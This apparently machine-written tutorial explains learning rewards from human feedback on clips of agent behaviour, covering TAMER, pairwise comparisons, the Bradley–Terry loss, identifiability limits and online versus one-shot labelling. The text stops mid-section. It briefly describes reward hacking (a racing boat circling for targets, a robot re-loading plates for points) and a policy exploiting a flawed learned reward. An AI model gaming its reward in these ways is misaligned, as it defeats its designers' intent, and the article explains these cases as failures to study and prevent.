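# Teaching agents interactively through human feedback on clips of behaviour

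## Training an agent by judging recordings of its behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for what it did, and shifts towards behaviour that earns higher scores. Usually a programmer writes the scoring rule. When nobody can write a good one, a person can teach the program instead by watching short recordings of its behaviour and responding to them, for instance by picking the better of two. A second program learns from these responses how to produce the scores, the first program trains on them, and the person then watches new recordings. Researchers developed the method on simulated cars, computer games and small robots. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the method's wider name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became prominent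 later through the tuning of language models.

### Agent, policy, reward and return

A household robot that has to clear the table after dinner is an *agent*, and the kitchen, with its table, plates and people, is its *environment*. At each step the robot receives an observation (camera images, joint angles) and takes an action, which may be as small as a motor command or as large as picking up a glass. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions.

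A *reward* is a number attached to each step: say +1 when a plate reaches the dishwasher and −10 when one hits the floor. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour. Many systems make later rewards count for less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a plate put away ten steps from now counts for about a third as much as one put away immediately. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return.

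Rewards are hard to write by hand. If the robot earns a point for every plate that enters the dishwasher, it can earn more by taking plates out and putting them back. If the penalty for breakages is too high, it may learn to leave the wine glasses on the table. The designer has to foresee such cases and also decide how to trade one goal against another, such as how much speed to give up for one fewer chipped bowl. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes how, in practice, designers write a reward, look at the resulting behaviour, and rewrite the reward until they can accept the result. The survey retells the case of an agent that steered a boat in a race and learned to hit special targets along the track, because that earned more reward than heading for the finish. This kind of failure, usually called *reward hacking*, can also happen with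 a learned reward.

Metz and colleagues think that for many real-world problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem. The household robot adds a further difficulty because the right reward differs between homes, depending on preferences such as where the owners want the bowls to go.

A person could instead show the robot what to do, but only if they can do the task themselves. Many robots have more moving parts than anyone can control through a simple interface, and flying a helicopter takes an expert. Teaching by judgement relies on people being able to recognise good behaviour that they can't produce. Someone who cannot fly a helicopter, for example, can often tell a steady hover from a bad one.

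### Two meanings of "demonstration clip"

A *clip*, also called a trajectory segment, is a short recording of behaviour. The teacher sees a few seconds of video, which the software represents as a list of observations and actions, (o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁) and so on.

The phrase "demonstration clip" is ambiguous because researchers use "demonstration" in two nearly opposite ways. In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025), Baraka, Idrees and colleagues use it to mean a teacher performing the task to show the robot how. In *APRIL* (2012), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag use it to mean the robot running a policy in front of an expert, who ranks the result. A recording of the teacher normally shows the task done well, but a recording of the robot may show it done very badly, especially early in training.

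A system can use recordings of both people and the agent. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes how Ibarz and colleagues (2018) compared recordings of people with recordings of the agent, assuming the human one was always better. From here on, a *demonstration* is a recording of a person performing the task, and a *rollout* is one run of the agent, from which clips come.

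### One turn of the cycle

Suppose the table-clearing robot has had some basic training and runs its current policy for a few hundred attempts, perhaps in simulation. Software stores every observation and action, and cuts out two eight-second clips. In one clip the robot carries a leaning stack of six plates, and in the other it slowly carries two. The teacher gets a *query*, which is a request to judge these clips, and prefers the one with two plates. This answer becomes a *label*.

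The teacher can also answer in other ways. Baraka and colleagues sort teaching signals into demonstrations, corrections, evaluations and rankings, and add natural language, which can serve several of these purposes. For example, the teacher might mark the moment when the stack begins to tip, explain that six plates are too many, or guide the arm through a better grip.

Next, software fits a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how much reward the teacher's judgements imply for each moment of behaviour. It adjusts the model until the clips the teacher preferred tend to have the higher predicted return. The teacher sees only a handful of clips, but the reward model can then score every step of every rollout. The agent trains on those scores, which changes its policy. For example, the robot might now carry two plates at a time and sweep the cutlery onto the floor to save a trip.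 No earlier clip showed that fault, but the next batch can, which lets the teacher respond to it.

The feedback is tailored in the sense that it responds to what this agent is doing now. Part of Baraka and colleagues' definition of interactive robot learning is that the person's input and the robot's behaviour must affect each other. One-shot collection gathers every label before training and then freezes the reward model, so the agent's behaviour during training can't affect the person's input.

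A judgement can also go out of date as the agent improves. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes an earlier system that assigned a weight to each situation the robot might be in, fitting the weights to an expert's rankings of the policies shown so far. A situation could earn a high weight early in training and lose it later, once there were better policies to compare. For example, touching a plate is progress for a robot that is just starting to learn, but it no longer counts as progress once the robot can carry the plate.

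### TAMER and live reward

People were guiding learning agents with their own feedback before anyone built this cycle. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite Cobot, a software agent in the online world LambdaMOO, as one of the first examples. Many users jointly supplied its feedback signals, which it treated as ordinary reward. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) instead had the agent learn a model of the trainer.

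TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The trainer watches the agent live and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent uses these presses to learn a function, Ĥ(*s*, *a*), that predicts how much the trainer would approve of action *a* in situation *s*. After a press worth *h*, the software adjusts the function to reduce the error, *h* − Ĥ(*s*, *a*). The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. If the trainer presses nothing, the function doesn't change, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left satisfied.

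Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning agents, a TAMER agent does not add up future approval, because Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already taken an action's long-term effects into account. For example, a trainer who sees a Tetris piece land badly disapproves at once, knowing the trouble it will cause later. The trainer's key press is then a direct label on a recent action, and the agent learns to predict these labels.

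Live labels arrive late, though. The delay hardly matters in Tetris, where the agent made less than one move per second, but it matters more in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge one action before the next. TAMER therefore spreads the feedback from each key press over several recent actions, according to how likely the trainer was to be reacting to each one. For Mountain Car, it spread the feedback evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press, which covers roughly three actions.

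Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, tested this with people, nine on Tetris and nineteen on Mountain Car. The instructions told Tetris trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 of training. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. The fastest-learning of the other methods cleared 5 by that point and took 120 games to reach 50. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games, whereas most TAMER trainers stopped within five because they thought they could get no further. The advantage was smaller in Mountain Car, where the human-trained agents on average beat a well-tuned conventional learner for the first five episodes and then ran about level with it. The trainers' knowledge thus gave the agents a fast start.

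Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to teach a physical robot, Nexi, to follow or avoid its trainer. In *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (2013), they note that a trainer has to micromanage an agent that ignores the future. The table-clearing robot's trainer, for example, would have to approve the reach, the grip and the lift in turn.

If a trainer mostly praises, an agent that maximises total future approval can do better by going round in circles than by finishing the task. Knox's thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012), calls this the "positive circuits" problem. Later work on reward models also modelled the teacher, as TAMER did, but used the model's output as a reward for the agent to sum, so that the agent could work out the intermediate steps itself.

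### Critiques of recorded play

Teaching by critique is slightly older than TAMER. In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2007), the teacher demonstrated a task to a robot and then critiqued the robot's own performance. The robot did not practise by itself between critiques. *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* (Judah, Roy and colleagues, 2010) added that practice and tested the combination with ten people who had never seen the system.

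The task was to command five soldiers against five enemies in Wargus, a real-time strategy game. Battles moved too fast and had too many units acting at once for the teacher to give feedback by key press during play, as in TAMER, and the controls were too difficult for good demonstrations. So the teacher watched a battle, paused it, scrolled back and forth, and marked actions as good or bad. The teacher could mark any action available to a soldier at that moment, including ones it had not taken. The agent then practised alone for three to seven minutes. Afterwards the software fitted policies to the teacher's marks and the game's own score, using eleven different weightings of the two, and kept the policy that fought best.

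The critiques helped. After 500 practice battles with no human input, the agent lost on one of the two maps (a score of −7.4) and barely won on the other (12.1). The score is the number of hit points left to the winning side, counted as negative when the agent loses. Using critiques alone, nine of the ten people trained an agent that scored at least 50. When the agent also practised, only six of the ten did, even though they had an hour instead of half an hour.

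Judah and colleagues suggest that the short sessions and the waiting caused that last result, which is more convincing than blaming practice itself. The teachers had to wait while the agent practised, and most of them gave only about half as much advice. Some also found that the agent came back worse and seemed to have ignored them. When the researchers replayed the recorded critiques of four of these teachers and allowed 100 practice battles, practice improved the results.

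The study also illustrates the trade-offs of replacing live feedback with recordings. A teacher can pause a recording and mark an exact moment, so the software doesn't have to estimate the teacher's reaction time. The teacher and the agent also don't have to work at the same time. A simulated agent can practise all night, and the teacher can review a few clips in the morning. But the teacher then has to wait for the next batch of clips to see whether a comment helped, whereas a live trainer sees the effect at once and can steer the agent's search by disapproving of one action until it tries another.

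### Comparing one run with another

A teacher comparing two behaviours only has to judge which is better, without the fixed standard of good that an approval key or a "good" mark requires. Akrour and colleagues turned to comparisons because of robot swarms, where an expert may know what the whole swarm should do but not what reward to give a single robot. In each round of APRIL, their 2012 system, the expert said whether a new rollout was better than the best one so far. The software described each rollout by the share of time the robot spent in each of its sensor-and-motor states, and fitted a weight to every state so that preferred rollouts scored higher.

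They tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment in which the agent chose drug doses. On both, it took about 15 rounds to match a method that started from a full expert demonstration. A program answered the questions in place of a human teacher, and in the cancer task it always preferred the rollout with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months. The experiment therefore measures how many consistent answers the algorithm needs, and human answers are less consistent. In separate work, *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag applied the approach to a physical e-puck robot, with a human expert as the intended teacher.

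An expert may dislike a whole rollout because of one fragment, as the APRIL paper acknowledges, and a single yes or no cannot show which fragment was at fault. Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked the teacher to compare two short clips that began in the same state. The clips lasted ten or twenty steps in three of the four test tasks, and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in a bicycle simulation. The teacher was again a program. It chose, with some random error, the clip that looked more like the behaviour of a good policy it had stored. The agents learned all four tasks.

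Starting both clips from the same state requires a simulator that software can set to any state, which is impossible in a real environment such as a kitchen. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) dropped this requirement, so a teacher could compare clips from different moments of ordinary rollouts.

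## Comparing two clips and fitting a reward

The teacher's answers are harder to interpret when the two clips come from different moments. One clip might open with the table-clearing robot already holding a plate, and the other with the robot stuck in a corner. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* handles this by treating each answer as noisy evidence about a hidden reward that adds up over the clip. Researchers still used this approach in 2026, sometimes with a program answering instead of the teacher.

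### Three processes running at once

The policy and the reward model, written r̂(o, a), are both neural networks. Three processes keep them up to date:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces rollouts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. Software cuts pairs of clips from the rollouts, favouring pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and sends them to the teacher.
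3. The reward model trains on the teacher's answers.

These processes run in parallel. While the teacher considers one query, the agent keeps training with the latest reward model, and new rollouts add to the supply of clips. The supply could still run out, in which case the contractors who did most of the teaching were instructed to wait a minute and refresh the page.

Because the reward model keeps changing during training, Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy towards actions that earned more reward. These methods had worked with changing rewards in earlier research. In the robot tasks, they also adjusted the bonus an agent earns for varying its actions, because an agent that stops exploring too early may never try the behaviour that a later version of the reward model scores highly.

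### Four possible answers

The teacher watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and presses the left or right arrow key to choose the better one, up for a tie, or down for "can't tell". The software stores the answer as two weights, μ(1) and μ(2). Choosing the first clip gives (1, 0), choosing the second gives (0, 1), and a tie gives (0.5, 0.5).

If the teacher can't compare the clips, the software discards the pair. It keeps ties, because a tie is evidence that both clips deserve about the same reward. The contractors' instructions for a pendulum-balancing task said to expect many ties, when the pendulum had fallen, and many "can't tells", when it was off the screen.

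The instructions also asked contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. For example, an agent with more lives left in a game earned no credit for them. This matters because the formula counts only the reward collected within each clip.

### From two sums to a probability

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, estimates contestants' strengths from the results of paired contests. It gives each contestant a positive strength *w*, and the first beats the second with probability *w*₁ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂).

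To use this for clips, the software has to turn rewards into strengths. Rewards can be negative, and they add up over a clip, whereas strengths are positive and matter only through their ratio. The exponential function converts one into the other. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over the first clip and R₂ the sum over the second. Setting *w* = exp(R) gives

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

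Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives an equivalent form:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

The probability therefore depends only on the difference between the sums. Equal sums give a probability of one half, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.72. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other. The sums have no discount factor, which amounts to assuming that the teacher doesn't mind when in the clip something happens.

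The reward model should give high probabilities to the answers that the teacher actually gave. Training therefore minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one comparison is

loss = −[μ(1) ln P(first preferred) + μ(2) ln P(second preferred)]

The software adds this up over all the training comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

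Papers from 2026 still use the formula. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) applies it to summed clip rewards and adds a "temperature" that sets how random the choices are. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses it to train a simulated robot arm, with a vision-language model (an AI system that interprets images and text) answering in place of a person.

### A worked example

Suppose the reward model's predictions add up to 2.0 for the clip in which the table-clearing robot carries two plates, and to 1.0 for the clip with the leaning stack of six. Since exp(2.0) ≈ 7.389 and exp(1.0) ≈ 2.718, the probability that the teacher prefers the two plates is

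7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718) ≈ 0.731

Christiano and colleagues then allow for careless answers by assuming that the teacher picks at random 10% of the time. Half of those random picks land on the first clip, so the probability becomes

0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.708

The loss depends on what the teacher goes on to answer:

| Teacher's answer | Loss |
|---|---|
| First clip is better | −ln 0.708 ≈ 0.345 |
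| Second clip is better | −ln 0.292 ≈ 1.231 |
| Equally good | average of the two ≈ 0.788 |
| Can't compare | none, since the software discards the pair |

If the two sums had been equal, the loss would have been 0.693 whatever the answer. Training on a tie therefore pushes the sums closer together, which lowers the tie's loss from 0.788 towards 0.693.

The 10% allowance matters most when the teacher makes a mistake on an easy pair. Suppose the sums differ by 10 and the teacher hits the wrong key. Without the allowance, the loss for that answer is about 10, and training may distort the reward model to fit the mistake. The allowance limits the loss to about 3, however far apart the sums are.

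The 10% figure was an assumption, though people do make errors at roughly this rate. In the user study for *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts' error rate was 12.8% with an ordinary pairwise interface. The two numbers measure slightly different things, because 10% is the rate of random answers, and half of those are right by chance. This produces errors on only 5% of the easiest pairs, and the formula gives further errors on close ones.

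The teacher compares whole clips, so the loss raises the predicted reward of every moment in the chosen clip and lowers it for every moment in the other. Over many comparisons, this separates good moments from bad. For example, a tipping stack of plates appears mostly in rejected clips, so its predicted reward falls. Empty floor appears about equally often in chosen and rejected clips, so the increases and decreases roughly cancel.

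A neural network trained on only a few hundred labels could memorise them. To guard against this, the researchers trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the labels, and averaged their predictions. They also held back about 37% of the data from each model to check how well it predicted labels it had not seen.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the formula's result when both clips are the same length. If every step earns 5 more and both clips last 20 steps, both sums rise by 100 and the difference stays the same. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) write in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the scores are fixed only up to a constant shift.

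The shift is harmless if every episode lasts equally long, but otherwise it can reverse the task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent in a maze that loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, so it does best by getting there quickly. If the learned reward is 2 points higher at every step, the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Yet every comparison of equal-length clips has the same result under both rewards.

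Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their own grid-world experiments, with human as well as synthetic preferences. The standard model did extremely badly until they fixed a zero point, by setting the reward after the end of an episode to zero and including clips that ran past the end. (They also propose a different model of preference, based on regret.)

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by no longer letting episodes vary in length. When a simulated robot fell over, for example, the episode continued and the hidden reward included a penalty, which the agent had to learn about. They said they did this because ending the episode when the robot falls reveals that falling matters. The change also made the constant shift harmless, although they did not present it that way.

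The scale of the reward is a separate problem. Doubling every reward leaves the order of the clips unchanged, so a teacher who never errs gives the same answers. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that error-free comparisons never determine this scale and sometimes leave more than the scale undetermined. An example from Knox and colleagues shows why this can matter. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize worth more than 0. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a perfectly consistent teacher who compares the outcomes ranks the prize above safety and safety above the loss, so the comparisons don't show which action is better.

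A teacher who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't, because the error rate indicates how much better one clip is than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a clip that wins 73% of the time is 1 unit better than its rival, and a clip that wins 88% of the time is 2 units better. This works only if people's mistakes follow the model's formula. Skalse and colleagues note that it also requires unlimited data, with the teacher judging each pair many times. In practice, a teacher sees most pairs only once.

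Even then, the unit of reward depends on the teacher. Knox and colleagues point out that making the teacher's choices less random changes the probabilities in the same way as scaling up the reward. So two teachers who want the same thing from the table-clearing robot will produce rewards of different sizes if one answers more carefully.

Christiano and colleagues normalise the learned reward before the agent trains on it, because reinforcement learning algorithms have settings that suit rewards of a particular size. If the rewards suddenly became a hundred times larger, for example, the small bonus for varied behaviour would stop having any effect. The researchers shift the reward to an average of zero and rescale it to a fixed standard deviation, which is 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. The value of 0.05 lets them keep the settings they used for the games' real scores. They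 also normalise each of the three reward models separately before averaging, so that a model with large outputs doesn't dominate the others.

Normalising the reward sets a convenient unit and zero point but adds no information beyond the comparisons. The choice of zero is safe here only because all episodes have the same length.

Real preferences may also fit no set of scores. A teacher might prefer clip A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of numbers can reproduce. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fitting procedure then finds the closest approximation the formula allows, giving more weight to pairs that come up more often. The learned reward therefore depends partly on which clips the teacher compared.

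### Results on simulated robots

The first experiments used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward or a four-legged "ant" walk. Each task had a known reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress. A human teacher answered 700 queries per task. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a synthetic teacher, which always chose the clip with the higher hidden reward. They also trained a set of agents directly on the hidden reward.

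With 700 labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight tasks, though progress was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gives more guidance because it assigns credit to behaviour that usually comes before success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task.

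On the ant task, the human labels did clearly better than the synthetic ones. The instructions told contractors to look first for a robot standing upright, and only then for speed. The true reward included a similar bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less helpful. The advantage seems to come more from well-chosen instructions than from human perception, since a program following the same instructions might have done just as well.

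The human results are much weaker evidence than the synthetic ones. Each synthetic curve on the robots averages five training runs, but each human curve shows only one. An author rather than a contractor gave the feedback on two of the eight tasks, and progress on the hopping robot was irregular because one contractor departed from the labelling schedule. Training on learned rewards varies a good deal from run to run, so a small gap between a human and a synthetic curve could easily be due to chance.

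### Results on Atari games

The second set of experiments used seven Atari games and 5,500 human labels per game. The agent saw the screen with the score blacked out so that the reward model couldn't learn to read it. Contractors were asked to play each game for five minutes before judging any clips.

These games were harder. With synthetic labels, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and approached it more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. They improved substantially on Breakout and Space Invaders but never matched it. Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often did about as well as roughly 3,300 synthetic ones, or 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may come from labelling errors, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and contractors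 working in bursts, which bunched the labels around a few stages of training.

Human teaching had its clearest success in Enduro, a driving game where the player scores by overtaking. An agent that steers at random hardly ever passes a car, so the real score gives it little to learn from. People tended to reward any progress towards passing. The agent trained on their feedback beat the same algorithm trained on the real score, and did about as well as DQN, another well-known learning method.

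The clearest failure was in Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers think short clips of this game may be confusing and hard to judge. As with the robots, each human curve is a single run, while each synthetic curve averages three, so the Enduro and Qbert results are better treated as suggestive than as measurements of the difference between human and synthetic labels.

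Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer a query, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For an Atari game, 5,500 pairs of 1.7-second clips come to about 5 hours of footage. The agent trained for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at normal speed, so the contractors saw roughly 0.6% of its play.

### A backflip and other tasks without a score

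The tasks so far already had reward functions, which makes progress easy to measure but also makes human teaching unnecessary. So Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours for which they had none:

- The one-legged hopping robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 queries in less than an hour.
- A two-legged running robot learned to move forward on one leg, from 800 queries in under an hour.
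- The Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 queries. It managed this for much of each episode, but changes in the background confused it.

The backflip shows the appeal of the method most clearly because it is easy to recognise but awkward to describe in code. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience but needed less than an hour of the teacher's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a working but less elegant flip.

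The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves, and they knew far more about the system than an ordinary user would. They judged the results by watching them, since there was no score to check. So the experiments show that people can teach such behaviours in about an hour, but not how reliably a newcomer could do it. Later work with the same kind of hopping robot needed less labelling. In the human experiments for *RIME* (2024), a method designed to tolerate mistaken labels, people spent about 5 minutes answering, or about 20 minutes including the wait for new clips.

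### How long a clip should be

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the Atari games. In a test with synthetic labels, Christiano and colleagues cut the robot clips to a single step, and the agents did much worse for the same number of comparisons. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less so per frame.

Longer clips also took people longer to judge, but even very short clips took a while because people had to work out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, judging time rose roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which this was true, so that people spent little of their time working out the situation. That length depends on the task, and Qbert may have needed longer clips.

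The user study in *PREFAB* (2026), a paper from another field, supports the point about context. Participants labelled their own emotions from recordings, and more than half the clips they saw were shorter than 6 seconds. The researchers think so many short clips probably tired participants when no preview supplied the context. But previews took time to watch, and could cancel out the time saved if the selected clips added up to more than about half the original recording.

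Knox and colleagues tested clip length with a synthetic teacher in 30 small grid worlds, varying the clips from 1 to 20 steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With the standard summed-reward model, longer clips generally led to better policies, and the effect was stronger when the teacher made no errors. This agrees with the 2017 finding about value per clip. It doesn't show that long clips are a good use of a person's time, because the experiment counted each comparison equally, whether the clips had 1 step or 20.

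Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, instead hold the total viewing time fixed. Their teacher can watch N steps in total, divided into clips of L steps, and judges both the reward within a clip and how well things are likely to go afterwards. They show that, with probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good a policy is stays below

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

Here γ is the discount factor and ν is the largest mistake the teacher makes about what happens after the clip. The first term grows with L because longer clips mean fewer of them, while the second shrinks because the teacher is then guessing about events further in the future, which count for less. With γ = 0.99, lengthening clips from 5 steps to 50 makes the first term about 3.2 times larger and cuts the second by about 36%. The best length depends on how large each term was to begin with.

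More viewing time shrinks only the first term, so it should favour longer clips. Assmus and colleagues found this pattern on a simulated running robot, using a synthetic teacher, six viewing budgets and clips of 5 to 40 steps. Middle lengths could beat both extremes, and the best length rose with the budget. The exact lengths are a poor guide for human teaching, though, because the method trains the policy directly, without a reward model, and in these experiments it queried the synthetic teacher 50 times about every pair.

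### Comparisons against numerical scores

A teacher could instead give each clip a numerical score. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could make them much more consistently than scores, especially on the robot tasks, but they don't report a measurement of this.

The researchers measured how well the software learned from each kind of label, using a program to supply either comparisons or the exact total reward of each clip. On the robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. So even exact totals can be harder to learn from than comparisons. Because a program supplied the labels, this test can't show which kind is easier for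 a person to give.

White, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a comparison carries only one bit of information, doesn't show how much better the preferred clip is, and doesn't let the teacher say that both are bad. They instead ask the teacher to rate one clip at a time, in a few categories such as "bad", "ok" and "good". Their software ranks the clips by predicted return and sets the category boundaries so that each category contains as many clips as the teacher put there. A teacher who calls almost everything "bad" therefore distorts the fitted reward less than if "bad" stood for a fixed score.

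With synthetic teachers, ratings beat comparisons on a simulated walking robot when there were five or six categories, and on a four-legged one when there were two or three. Adding more categories worsened results on the four-legged robot, possibly because of where the researchers had set the boundaries between the synthetic teacher's categories. Each rating query showed one clip rather than two, so ratings used half as much footage for the same number of queries. When White and colleagues tested people, ratings could again outperform comparisons. Participants also found rating less demanding, discouraging and frustrating, which challenges the usual reason for preferring comparisons.

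Larger synthetic tests support the same conclusion. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including comparisons and ratings from 1 to 10. Other kinds matched or beat comparisons across the environments. However, a program computed the ratings from the true return, whereas a person would have to decide what a 7 means and remember how they had used the scale an hour before. When the researchers added noise, the rewards learned from ratings and from comparisons both lost accuracy more quickly than those learned from descriptions of typical situations.

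People do use rating scales unevenly. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that its eight participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, which a synthetic teacher would not do. But agents that learned from their ratings did only slightly worse than agents that learned from synthetic ones. With a suitable learning method, the inconsistency that worried Christiano and colleagues may therefore have little effect on performance.

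The evidence favours comparisons most strongly over exact scores on an open-ended scale, and only weakly over ratings in a few broad categories. However, the human studies of ratings are small, and the best choice may depend on the stage of training. Early on, when every clip of the table-clearing robot is poor, ratings are useful because they can show that both clips in a pair are bad. Later, when most clips deserve a "good", only a comparison can separate them. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines the two for the related problem of picking the best items from a set. It uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to place each item roughly, and comparisons to separate close ones.

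## Collecting feedback throughout training or only once

Feedback can be collected throughout training or only once, whether the teacher compares clips or rates them. Both approaches can use the same interface, the same formula for fitting rewards and the same learning algorithm. They differ in whose behaviour the teacher sees and in whether the reward model can still change as the agent trains.

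| | Interactive collection | One-shot collection |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | The agent's current behaviour | Behaviour recorded before training, by an untrained agent, another agent or a person |
| Timing of labels | In batches throughout training | All before training |
| Reward model | Keeps changing as labels arrive | Stays fixed |
| A fault that appears late in training | Shows up in new clips, where the teacher can reject it | Never reaches the teacher |

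Papers on language models usually call these procedures *online* and *offline* RLHF. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, describes them as one pipeline with two sources of data. A fixed reference model generates every response that people compare in the offline version, while the latest policy generates each new set of responses in the online version.

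"Offline" has a second meaning in *offline reinforcement learning*, where the agent learns only from stored recordings and doesn't act during training. An agent with one-shot labels may still practise for millions of steps and so reach situations that no clip showed, whereas an offline agent's algorithm usually keeps it close to the recorded behaviour. Most of the evidence against one-shot collection comes from agents that kept practising, while many of the good results for it come from offline agents.

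Interactive collection is also separate from *active query selection*, in which software picks the clips predicted to be most informative. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, collected labels throughout training but picked the clips at random. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) instead uses experimental design, the branch of statistics for planning measurements, to divide a labelling budget among candidate pairs in advance. When a study combines interactive collection with active query selection, either could explain an improvement.

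### How a reward model fails on behaviour it has not seen

Suppose the table-clearing robot has had some basic training and usually carries one or two plates, but on one trip in a hundred it grabs six and drops them. If the teacher sees 100 clips chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them shows a six-plate trip. In that case, the reward model learns that more plates are better, because that rule fits every answer so far.

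| Load | Share of trips before training | Share of trips after training | Reward the teacher would give | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 plate | 60% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 plates | 39% | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 6 plates | 1% | 100% | −3 | 6 |

Before training, the average predicted reward is 1.44 and the average reward the teacher would give is 1.35, so the reward model looks accurate. Training then moves the robot towards the load with the highest prediction. The predicted average rises to 6 while the real one falls to −3. The model hasn't changed, but its average error has grown from 0.09 to 9 because the robot now spends all its time in the one situation the model gets wrong.

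*Distribution shift* is a change in the situations an agent meets. It would cause errors even if the robot's behaviour drifted at random. Training makes these errors worse because it favours behaviour the model rates highly, whether that behaviour is good or just overrated.

With interactive collection, six-plate trips would appear in the clips as the robot made more of them. Once they make up a fifth of all trips, about a third of random pairs compare six plates with a smaller load. The reward model predicts a 98% chance that the teacher will prefer six plates to two. When the teacher chooses two, the loss for that answer is about 4, and training on it lowers the prediction for six plates.

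The opposite error is harder to correct. If the reward model underrates a good method, such as using a tray, the robot stops using it, so new clips don't show it and the teacher can't correct the rating. Theorists therefore add deliberate exploration to online collection. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proposes asking about the uncertain differences in reward that matter most for improving the policy.

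### Labels only from the start of training

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reports an early test in which Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the beginning of training but otherwise kept the method the same. A program provided the labels. The robot tasks used 700 labels and five training runs per task, and the Atari games used about 5,000 labels and three runs per game.

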